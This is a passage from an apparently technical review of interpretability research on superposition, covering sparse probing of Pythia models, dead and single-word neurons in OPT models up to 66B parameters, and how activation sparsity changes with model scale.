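Katta's argument has four premises: models of equal size but different shape reach the same loss; models with the same loss on the same data have the same features; each feature belongs to one layer; and, based on compressed sensing, the density of features in a layer depends only on how sparse they are. Model B packs its features twice as densely as model A, so its features would have to be sparser. But sparsity is a property of the data, so the same feature can't be rarer in one model than in another trained on the same text. The two claims therefore cannot both be true.

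The last premise is the weakest. Compressed sensing gives a maximum density, and Katta treats it as the density that models actually have. If the maximum were 22 features per dimension, model A could have 5 and model B 10 without contradiction. The contradiction appears only if model A's density is more than half the maximum, and Katta gives no evidence that it is.

### How much the shape of a model matters

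The premise about loss comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports that the ratio of width to layers could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The two models are nearly the same size, and by Katta's accounting the wide one would have to hold about three times as many features per dimension.

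In later results, loss is more sensitive to a model's shape. For *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The deeper model therefore gave the correct next token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average, a large gap for a 7% difference in size.

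*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits separate contributions of width and depth to the loss and derives a best ratio of width to depth. Pythia and GPT-3 are both close to that ratio. Loss should change slowly near the best shape and faster farther away, so both findings could be right. Katta needs the ratio to change only eightfold, well within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The premise of equal loss is therefore reasonable as an approximation, with losses equal to within a few percent.

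### Features that last for several layers

Katta divides the features by the number of layers, as if each one existed in a single layer. But a feature that an early layer writes to the residual stream can stay there for many layers. If each feature lasts for a fixed number of layers, say three, Katta's conclusion holds and model B is still twice as dense. If each lasts for a fixed fraction of the model's depth, every layer of both models holds the same number of features. Model B has twice the room for them, so it is half as dense, which reverses the conclusion.

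Counting each feature once makes more sense for computation, since a model may need to compute a feature only once and can then pass it on. But the limit on how many features a layer can compute depends on its number of parameters. Each layer of model B has four times as many parameters as a layer of model A, so under Adler and Shavit's limit it can compute about four times as many new features, the increase that Katta's table requires.

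Katta suggests that features might grow with the square of the width but expects this would require a completely different compression scheme. Adler and Shavit get close to that growth with ordinary superposition, at least for very sparse on/off features. Storage could still be a problem, because if model B holds four times as many features per layer and each is active as often as before, four times as many are active at once in only twice the dimensions.

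Katta also considers features spread over the neurons of several layers. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, because model B has half as many neurons in total. The number of features would also have to grow faster than the number of neurons.

### Whether equal loss means equal features

Katta assumes this premise without testing it. Loss is an average over all tokens, so two models can have the same loss while one is better at recalling names and the other at following long arguments. A deep model could also reach an answer through intermediate features that a shallow model doesn't have.

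Model B would need to have only half as many features as model A to remove the contradiction completely. That difference may matter less than it seems, because under the 1/i importance curve used earlier, the less important half of 2.4 million features accounts for only about 4.5% of the total importance. A share of total importance is not the same as a percentage of loss, but this suggests that models with nearly equal loss could differ in a great many rare features.

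Katta's argument shows that three claims can't all be true: models of different shapes have identical features, each feature belongs to one layer, and every layer is full. It doesn't show that superposition fails in wide models, or that wide models have different features.

### How much of its capacity a model uses

These limits don't guarantee that training finds an efficient arrangement. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Trained on the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100, with five to seven neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron. The width and data were the same, so the difference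 came from the training objective.

The unknown constants matter too. In one of Hänni and colleagues' results, the number of neurons needed grows only as the eighth power of log F, where F is the number of features, but Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ F)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. Formulas like this describe how a limit grows at very large sizes, and we can't use them to calculate how many features fit in a layer of Pythia.

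Even an exact limit would not tell us whether the number of features per dimension rises or falls as models grow. If the maximum were 145 features per dimension at every width, the actual number could rise from 5 in a small model to 20 in a large one, or fall from 20 to 5, and stay within the limit.

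## Sparse probing of Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

The limits in the previous section are loose enough to fit almost any trend, so we need measurements on real models. Gurnee and colleagues made the first systematic measurements across model sizes. They measured how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a given feature in seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters. On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in the larger models, but the effect varied widely by feature. Features for programming languages followed the trend, those for parts of speech barely changed, and some of the simplest features were spread across more neurons in larger models.

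If one neuron can signal a feature alone, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. But the test measures concentration, not the three quantities in the first section, which are the number of dedicated neurons, their share of all neurons, and packing density. The seven models have the same training text but differ in both width and depth, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

### How a sparse probe works

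A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. The probes here are linear, meaning they multiply each neuron's activation by a learned weight and compare the sum with a threshold. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons in a layer, rather than all of them. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron carries most of the information about the property, but if the score keeps improving until k = 50, the information is spread across many neurons.

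Gurnee and colleagues assembled more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections:

| Collection | Features | Example | What the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 9 | French | Average over a passage |
| Programming language | 9 | Python | Average over a passage |
| Source of the text | 9 | Wikipedia | Average over a passage |
| Part of speech | 16 | Verb | One token |
| Grammatical dependency | 29 | Subject of a passive verb | One token |
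| Morphology | 22 | Past tense | One token |
| Plain text | 11 | All capitals | One token |
| Compound words | 21 | "social security" | Last token of the phrase |
| LaTeX | 14 | Superscript | One token |
| Facts about people | 17 | Is a politician | The surname |

A layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10²⁹ sets of eight, too many to try. For the comparison across sizes, the researchers used a shortcut they call adaptive thresholding. They kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They then trained probes with k falling from 256 to 1, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights and retraining on only those.

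A shortcut could miss the best neurons, so they also compared six ways of choosing between one and eight neurons, including one that searches for a provably optimal set within a time limit. Apart from random choice, the methods' scores were within about 0.02 of each other for each number of neurons. Averaged over models and features, the best single neuron scored about 0.83 out of 1, and the best eight about 0.9. One random neuron scored 0.57 and eight scored 0.76, so a good deal of even a high score may come from information available almost everywhere in the layer.

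The score is F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the fraction of true positives that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each model and feature, Gurnee and colleagues took the F1 of the best layer on held-out data, then averaged these scores over the features in each collection. The averages are easier to compare between model sizes than between collections, because F1 depends on the share of positive examples. A probe that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive, as in the collection for a person's gender, but only 0.20 when 11% are, as in the one for natural languages.

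### Which features became more concentrated

Probes needed fewer neurons to detect programming languages and facts about people in larger models. They needed about the same number at every size for parts of speech and compound words, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. Some of the simplest plain-text features seemed most concentrated in the smallest models. The researchers also looked at the best single neuron for individual features. Some features had a neuron that detected them well only in models above a certain size. For others, the best neuron's performance rose and fell from one size to the next with no clear pattern.

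The average increase in concentration therefore depends on which features were on the list, and nobody knows what a representative list would look like. A list with more facts and programming languages would have given a steeper trend, and one with more grammar would have given a flatter one.

Two kinds of feature were not sparse. No small set of neurons was enough to detect prefixes or suffixes, perhaps because the token's embedding already contains that information. Probes for false statements kept improving as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these probes detect surprising continuations rather than falsehood.

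Selection also favours the larger models. Pythia 6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M, so the best match for a feature comes from a much larger pool and would likely improve somewhat even if the typical neuron became no more specialised. Testing on held-out data keeps lucky fits from counting but doesn't remove this advantage. The flat results for part of speech and compound words are more striking because the larger models had this advantage and still did no better.

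Even the flat features, however, became more concentrated as a share of the layer. A probe with k = 256 uses one-eighth of the neurons in a layer of the 70M model and one sixty-fourth in the 6.9B model. A feature that needs five neurons in both models would therefore take up one-eighth as large a share of the layer in the 6.9B model.

### Features learned in order of usefulness

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes for the mixed results. The first comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or quanta. Each piece is either learned or not, and models learn the most frequently used pieces first. A larger model has room to learn more of the less frequently used ones.

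The theory explains why loss falls smoothly with size even though a model learns each piece all at once. Suppose that the piece ranked i is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a above 1, and that lacking it raises a model's loss by a fixed amount on each of those tokens. Once a model has learned the first n pieces, the avoidable loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^(a−1). With a = 1.5, a model that learns 100 times as many pieces has one-tenth of the avoidable loss. Michaud and colleagues automatically grouped the behaviour of language models into such pieces and tentatively found that their frequencies roughly follow a power law with about the right exponent.

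A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. At a = 1, the theory also predicts no improvement with size, because the tail adds up to infinity, but real models do improve. The 1/i importance curve used in earlier sections is this borderline case.

For the probed features, the theory suggests that even the 70M model has learned parts of speech and common compound words, so these change little with scale. Facts about people come later in the order of learning and get their own neurons only in larger models. The theory describes which pieces a model learns but doesn't cover neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues also have to assume that a feature keeps roughly the same arrangement of neurons once a model has learned it.

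That assumption doesn't fit well with the capacity account from the toy models, in which features that share dimensions in a narrow network each get more of a dimension as the network widens. On that account, compound words should have become more concentrated. One possible reason they didn't is that they interfere with each other very little. A token can end "social security" or "prime factors" but not both, so the two features are never present at once, which is when interference does harm. A model would then gain little by giving one of these phrases its own neuron, and could use the extra neurons for something else.

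### When one neuron becomes three

The second suggested cause is feature splitting, which can make a probe's score fall even as the neurons become more specialised.

Take the all-capitals feature from the first section, and suppose that a small model has one neuron that fires on every all-capitals token and nothing else. Its F1 is 1. A larger model has three neurons instead, for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, and each covers a third of the cases perfectly. The best single neuron now has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3:

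F1 = 2 × 1 × 1/3 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

Two of the neurons together score 0.8, and all three score 1. The larger model has three times as many dedicated neurons, but a reader who saw only these scores would conclude that it spreads the feature over more neurons, as it would in superposition.

Superposition can give the same single-neuron score. For example, three neurons might all fire on every all-capitals token, while each also fires on two unrelated features of its own that are as common in the data as all-capitals tokens.

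| | Three specialists | Three shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of one neuron | 1 | 1/3 |
| Recall of one neuron | 1/3 | 1 |
| F1 of one neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neurons that fire on an all-capitals token | One | All three |

Precision and recall help distinguish the two cases, as does checking which neurons fire together. Gurnee and colleagues found that their compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which fits the right-hand column. They also found neurons that appear to be specialized, including one in the 6.9B model that fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

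Splitting could explain why simple text features looked more concentrated in small models, without counting against the capacity account. It would count against that account if the features had instead lost their neurons to sharing. Gurnee and colleagues did not test which happened, but they propose a fairly direct test, which is to train a probe to predict a coarse neuron's activation from a small set of finer ones.

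### Shared neurons in the early layers

The compound words gave the clearest evidence of superposition. The probes had to separate "social security" from phrases that share only its first or second word. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but when Gurnee and colleagues tested these neurons on much more text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

A model can still identify the phrase by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security" and for hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B that behave much like this, and the sum of their activations separates the phrase nearly perfectly from all other word pairs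 they observed.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these features lie along directions unrelated to neurons. They compared the 50 best neurons for each phrase with the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. The neurons were better predictors, so the neuron axes seem to matter.

They also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. Imagine n features, only one of which can be present at a time, stored as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α. A reader takes the dot product with a feature's direction, adds an offset b, and applies a ReLU. For exact recovery, the right feature must read 1 and its nearest neighbours 0:

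α² + b = 1

α² cos(360°/n) + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/n)). The radius and the offset both grow quickly as the circle fills up:

| Features on the circle (n) | Radius (α) | Offset (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19.4 |

So crowding should produce neurons with both large input weights and large negative offsets. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron in every model and found that the early layers differed strikingly from the rest. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the later ones.

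This evidence is suggestive at best. The construction has a separate reader for each feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues can only argue that crowding among neurons probably accompanies it. Even a neuron dedicated to one word pair needs a negative offset, as in the ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) of the previous section, and detecting word pairs seems to be a large part of what early layers do. The comparison is also between layers of the same model, so it is evidence about depth, not about what happens as models get wider.

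### Removing the French neuron

The best candidates for dedicated neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the kind of text. One neuron in Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Other neurons respond to French text or to US patent documents. The probes for these features used activations averaged over whole passages, so a neuron for French nouns could be mistaken for a neuron for French. Gurnee and colleagues then checked the activations token by token.

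They then set single neurons to zero on every token and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. These ratios are close, but the comparison uses only one neuron from each model. The smaller effect could mean that the larger model has several neurons for French, either copies or specialists, or that it also recognises French in other ways. None of these possibilities would make the French neuron less dedicated to French, because how much a neuron affects the loss doesn't determine how many features it responds to.

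Removing single neurons had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by gender, occupation, or whether they were alive. The neurons may respond to a fact that earlier layers computed, or other neurons may compensate for the loss. Either way, a neuron can predict a feature very well without the model depending on it.

### What the scores can hide

When a probed feature combines simpler ones, it can be hard to tell apart from superposition, even if each simpler feature has its own perfect neuron. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe would score poorly using any one of these neurons but well using all three. Checking which neurons fire together doesn't help, because all three fire on every positive example, just as superposed neurons would.

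Rare features are probably a bigger problem, because positive examples are far more common in probing datasets than in ordinary text. In the compound-word data, 20% of the examples are positive. A neuron that fired on all 2,000 positives and on 0.1% of the 8,000 negatives would make eight mistakes and have an F1 of 0.998. But if the phrase occurred once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, and the neuron still fired on 0.1% of everything else, then in a million tokens it would fire about 10 times on the phrase and 1,000 times on other things, so about 99% of its activations would be on something other than the phrase.

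Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a neuron for the titles of arXiv papers, which had an F1 above 0.95 even though titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, so the neuron was more specific to titles than it appeared from the raw counts. Another neuron, in the 70M model, fires on "prime factors" and many other phrases. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 examples would probably conclude that the neuron responds specifically to German.

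People also choose the labels. In their work on recurring neurons, Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the category is mammals and polysemantic if it is species. The French neuron raises a similar problem, since it also fires on French names in text that isn't French.

Word forms further complicate the labels. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activations for words with several meanings, such as "bank". In nine models from 110M to 70B parameters, three of them from the Pythia family, activations overlapped more for the same word used in two senses than for two synonyms. A neuron that fires on "bank" as both a lender and a riverside may therefore be responding only to the word. A conservative correction for this effect removed the polysemantic label from about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons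 that a standard score had flagged. The effect appeared at every size they tested, so it probably inflates counts of polysemantic neurons in both small and large models.

All seven models belong to the Pythia family and were trained on the same text. The study used an early version of the models, which their developers have since updated. Gurnee and colleagues think it unlikely that their results are specific to Pythia but don't rule it out. They are less confident that the results carry over to features that vary by degree, because they probed only binary features.

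### Probing after 2023

Later studies cover more model families, but none repeats the full sweep over k on all the original features. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether linear probes can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, using 67 datasets that each cover one kind of contrast. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets in Pythia 14M and on 63 in Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of success. This supports the idea that larger models represent more features in a form that linear probes can read. The study doesn't measure how few neurons a probe needs, and the training data differs between model families.

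Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, reused three of the Gurnee collections on six Pythia sizes from 70M to 6.9B, but started from neurons instead of features. They took 1,000 random neurons from each model and scored each activation by its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance. The average score over all inputs is about 1 for any neuron. In a dataset of nine equally common languages, a neuron that fires equally on every French passage and on nothing else scores 8 on French. For each neuron, they found the feature with the highest average score and measured how far it stood out from the rest of the data. It stood out less in larger models, and they concluded that monosemanticity declines with scale.

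The result of Wang and colleagues seems to contradict that of Gurnee and colleagues, but the two studies sample neurons differently. Suppose every Pythia model had exactly 20 neurons dedicated to languages. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain 1.6 of them on average in the 70M model and 0.04 in the 6.9B model. The typical neuron would look less specialised in the larger model, while the best neuron for each language stayed just as good. A neuron in the large model could also score low because it is dedicated to something outside the nine labels, such as a particular sport. The result is therefore good evidence that a smaller share of neurons specialises in the labelled features, but it doesn't show whether the number of dedicated neurons falls.

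*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides useful follow-up evidence on compound words. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few of its units active at a time, and researchers use its units as cleaner substitutes for neurons. In every Gemma, Qwen and Llama model tested, ordinary neurons generally did as well as transcoder units or better on a standard set of probing tasks. The tasks where transcoder units did better consistently involved two-word phrases.

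Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore probed for 1,500 more phrases. The best neurons still had a mean AUC of 0.988, which means that a neuron ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 98.8% of the time. But the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder units and for almost none of the neurons. The probes had found neurons that respond to a phrase but aren't dedicated to it, so the rare-feature problem also appears in models much newer than Pythia.

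They also report that single neurons account for more of what transcoders learn in larger models. In Gemma 3, two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of transcoder units that closely match one neuron rises from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model. But all of these transcoders have about 262,000 units, while the number of neurons in a layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504, so a larger fraction of the units could match a neuron. Several units can also match the same neuron. Nor does a match mean that the neuron is dedicated to one feature. A neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder unit's, but its full range of activations was noticeably more mixed.

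One model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, did have neurons for many of the phrases. The strongest activations of the best neuron contained the right phrase in 20.1% of cases. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its MLP neurons into groups called experts and runs only a few experts on each token. It has 92,224 neurons per layer and a width of 2,816, or about 33 neurons per dimension of the residual stream, compared with four in Gemma 3 27B. Its residual stream is only about half as wide as Gemma 3 27B's, so extra width can't explain the result. The larger number of neurons might explain it, and so might the experts, since a neuron that runs only on some kinds of text has fewer chances to respond to unrelated things.

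## Unused neurons and single-word neurons in OPT models up to 66 billion parameters

Probing starts from a list of features and looks for neurons that match them. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) instead started from the neurons and recorded which tokens activated each one. They studied OPT, a family of models that Meta AI released in 2022, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In larger models, more early-layer neurons never fired, and more of the others responded to only one word. This looks like unused capacity, but it is in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues saw the strongest signs of superposition.

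OPT suits this kind of study because its activation function is ReLU, which outputs either exactly zero or a positive number, so it is clear whether a neuron fired. As in Pythia, width and depth grow together in larger models.

### Neurons that never fire

Voita and colleagues ran the OPT models on over 20 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, code, court opinions and medical abstracts. They called a neuron dead if it never fired. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Live neurons also fired less often in larger models, and least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

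To turn these shares into counts, we need the layer sizes. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists 64 layers and a width of 9,216 for the 66B model. It doesn't list the number of neurons per layer, but the usual four per dimension would make 36,864. That is consistent with the neuron indices Voita and colleagues mention, which go up to 35,511.

One layer of the 66B model has as many neurons as the whole 125M model (12 layers of 3,072). If 70% of them are dead, about 11,000 are still alive, more than three times the total in a layer of the 125M model. So the number of live neurons per layer rose even though their share fell. Each neuron has 9,216 input weights and 9,216 output weights, so the dead neurons in such a layer hold about 480 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the entire 125M model.

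Dead neurons also affect packing density. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, its features share the other 30%, so there are 3.3 times as many features per live neuron as per neuron overall.

### The test for a token detector

For the live neurons, Voita and colleagues used a sample of over 5 million tokens and looked for neurons that act as detectors for particular tokens. A neuron had to pass three steps:

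1. Between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep only the ones on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time they appear.
3. The tokens that remain must still account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, 500 of them on "weather", 460 on "Weather" and 40 on other tokens. It passes the first step because two tokens cover 96% of its activations. If it fires on 98% of the occurrences of each, it is a detector. But if it fires on only 60% of the occurrences of "Weather", the second step removes that token. "weather" alone covers only half of the activations, so the neuron is not counted as a detector.

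A neuron counts as a detector only if its precision and recall are both at least 95%. The test uses ordinary text, so it largely avoids the problem that probing datasets have with rare features. The detectors are probably the best evidence so far of dedicated neurons in a large model.

The 66B model has 5,351 detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Together, the detectors cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary, but no single layer covers more than about 1,500. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't.

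The 66B model has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, or 2,359,296 in total, so the detectors are 0.23% of its neurons. If they are all in the first half of the network, where the analysis concentrates, they are 0.45% of the neurons there. Larger models have more detectors, but not necessarily a larger share. In the 125M model, 84 detectors would match the 66B model's overall share.

The count could be too high because the three steps set no minimum number of activations and don't require the five tokens to be related. For example, a neuron that fired twice, on the only two occurrences of a rare word, would pass. The count could also be too low, because a neuron dedicated to "social security" would fail if it didn't fire on most occurrences of "security". Voita and colleagues repeated the analysis for sequences of two and three tokens and again found more specialised neurons in larger models, with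 an even wider gap between large and small ones.

Over 80% of the detectors make the token they detect less likely to be predicted next. For example, the "weather" neuron makes "weather" less likely as the next word and "patterns" and "conditions" more likely. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove the current word from the residual stream. If so, they may also make room there for other features.

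### Two exceptions to the trend

The 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't respond selectively to a few tokens as those in the other models do. Size can't be the reason, because the next smaller and larger models, at 125M and 1.3B, have both dead neurons and token-selective ones. Voita and colleagues point out that the 350M model rescales its activations after each attention and MLP block, while the other models do so before. This is only one model, but it suggests that a minor design choice can affect the number of dead neurons more than a large change in size.

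Neurons that respond to position in the text also go against the trend. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten of these neurons each activate over certain ranges of positions, and together they cover every position. Models smaller than 6.7B rely heavily on such neurons, but the larger ones don't have them. The capacity account predicts that features keep their dedicated neurons as a model grows, unless the features become less important. Positional features may have become less important, since Voita and colleagues suspect that larger models depend less on absolute position.

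### Few concepts or many?

Voita and colleagues attribute the dead neurons and the detectors to the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers deal with shallow patterns, such as individual words, and these are few enough that a large model can dedicate neurons to them. Later layers deal with meaning, which involves far too many concepts for each to have its own neuron.

This explanation applies the toy models' fixed-set account to early layers only. The detectors don't fit it well. Some layers have over 25,000 dead neurons, yet about 40,000 tokens have no detector anywhere in the model. If dedicating a neuron to a word were useful and neurons were plentiful, we would expect more detectors, though the model may not need them because each token's embedding already identifies it. The list of shallow patterns may also be long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and the shared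 neurons in Pythia's early layers responded to such pairs.

The conflict may arise because OPT uses ReLU while Pythia uses GELU, a smoother function. But ReLU doesn't always produce dead neurons. OPT-350M uses ReLU and has none, and Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found none in the first encoder layer of T5-Base, an older Google model with ReLU, on about 410,000 tokens. Dead neurons also occur without ReLU. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports them concentrated in the early layers of both OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, which uses GELU.

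A better explanation is that the two studies describe different neurons. Detectors are less than 1% of the early neurons, even by a generous count. Each layer still has thousands of other live neurons, which could be shared by as many features as those in Pythia.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, observed a similar pattern in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. Only 13% of first-layer neurons fired at all in a batch of 8,192 tokens, compared with 96% in the last layer. But of the first-layer neurons active in a 512-token passage, about a third fired on at least 31% of the tokens, far too often for a neuron dedicated to one word. This doesn't fully match OPT, where live neurons fire least often on average in the layers with the most dead ones, although that average could hide a minority that fire often.

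The studies may also measure crowding in different parts of the model. The weight signature that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia is evidence about the residual stream. In OPT-66B, 50,000 token directions have to fit into 9,216 dimensions, so even a neuron dedicated to "weather" would need a large negative offset to stay inactive on other words. A layer full of such neurons could produce the same signature. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would reconcile the two sets of results.

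### Why a model leaves neurons unused

Training leaves most neurons in early layers idle, which seems strange if those layers are short of room. Part of the reason is that when a ReLU neuron is off, a small change to its weights doesn't change its output, so training has no signal for improving those weights. A neuron that is off for every input therefore stays off unless earlier layers change what it receives.

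Wild and Anderson tested whether unused neurons are surplus. They trained a model, counted the neurons each layer used, and trained a second model with only that many in each layer. If the unused neurons had been surplus, the second model should have used nearly all of its own. Instead, its first layer used 1,364 of 7,455 neurons, or 18%, compared with 23% in the same layer of the first model. The second model also performed substantially worse, so it left neurons unused even though it could have benefited from more capacity.

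In another run, Wild and Anderson switched off every neuron that was inactive 5% of the way through training, about 30% of the total, and saw no statistical difference in accuracy. Switching off the same number at random made performance collapse. They suggest that only a certain fraction of the random starting weights suits what a layer needs to learn. If so, a model needs many candidate neurons early in training but can do without the unsuccessful ones later.

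The training algorithm also affects how many neurons go unused. *Aurora* (2026) found that many neurons died early and permanently under the Muon optimizer, but not under a variant called U-NorMuon. This happened with both squared-ReLU MLPs and SwiGLU, the gated design common in recent models. The optimizer doesn't change how many concepts the text contains, so a low ratio of concepts to neurons can't explain the difference.

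Reviving dead neurons doesn't necessarily help much. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model with a penalty on neuron activity, which left more than 30% of its neurons dead. Repeatedly resetting the weights of dead neurons brought almost all of them back. Average accuracy on test tasks rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, and the loss did not improve. Both versions had about 29 active neurons per layer on each token, so the penalty may have limited the model more than the number of live neurons did.

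Extra neurons may also add less if the residual stream they write to stays the same width. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) widened the MLPs of models with 70 to 250 million parameters without widening the stream. They measured how many directions account for most of the variation in neuron activity. Doubling the number of neurons raised that count by only about a third to a half, though the fits were rather noisy. Most of the new directions carried little variation. OPT widens the stream and the MLPs together, so this is at most part of the explanation for its dead neurons.

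### Dead or tuned to rare inputs

A neuron that never activates in a sample of 20 million tokens might still respond to something rare. If its activations were scattered independently through the text, we could say with 95% confidence that it fires on at most one in 6.7 million tokens. But OPT's training corpus has about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron firing at that rate would fire about 27,000 times in one pass through it, which could be enough to learn a rare name or a phrase from an obscure language. Rare topics also tend to cluster in particular documents, so a sample is more likely to miss them.

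Voita and colleagues allow for both possibilities and argue that the second would further support their idea of dedicated neurons. The first would not support it, because a neuron that never fires doesn't detect anything.

Evidence from other models suggests that unused neurons are dead rather than detectors of rare words. *Stochastic activations* (2025) studies a 1.5B-parameter ReLU model in which 94.8% of activations are zero. In the layer it examines, a large fraction of neurons have input weights with a norm less than a thousandth of the average. These neurons are probably dead, because a rare-word detector would need substantial weights to respond to its word. Weight decay steadily shrinks weights during training, so it would produce such small norms in neurons that receive no other updates. Wild and Anderson's masking experiment also suggests that unused neurons are dead, but losing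 the detectors for a few rare words would barely change average accuracy.

### Do newer models show the same trend?

Most recent models use gated MLPs with SiLU or GELU, whose outputs are seldom exactly zero, so researchers usually study activation sparsity instead of counting dead neurons. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose activations are zero or negligible on a given token. A model can be very sparse without having any dead neurons. If every neuron fired on a different 1% of tokens, for example, the model would be 99% sparse but have no dead neurons.

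Papers define "small enough to ignore" differently. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) skips the neurons that contribute least until perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by 1%. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and looks for the point where the model loses 1% of its accuracy.

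| Study | Models | What grew | Share of neurons active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | T5, ReLU | Neurons per layer | Fell, but the number rose |
| Wild and Anderson | Six layers, ReLU | Neurons per layer | Fell |
| Cetin and colleagues | 0.5B to 2B, ReLU with penalty | Layers and training data | Fell from 0.7% to 0.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.1B to 1.2B, ReLU and SiLU | Width and depth in similar proportion | Nearly constant |
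| Szatkowski and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Width and depth | Share needed fell |

Luo and colleagues' results are the main counterexample. They estimated the share of active neurons each model would have with unlimited training data. From 0.1B to 1.2B parameters, this share rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. Individual tokens also activated similar shares of neurons at each size. Differences in model shape don't explain the disagreement with OPT. OPT models get wider relative to their depth as they grow, but widening Luo and colleagues' 0.1B model relative to its depth either made its neurons more active or had no clear effect. Their models are much smaller than the largest OPT models, though, so sparsity could still rise at larger sizes.

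Szatkowski and colleagues found that in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models could generally do without a larger share of their activations. This is evidence that a larger share of neurons in larger models matters little on any one token, but it doesn't show that the same neurons are idle on every token.

None of these studies counts dead neurons across different sizes of a single recent model family, so the evidence that their share grows with scale still comes mainly from OPT. Limited evidence suggests that newer designs may have few dead neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* finds consistently low numbers in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and tentatively attributes this to SiLU.

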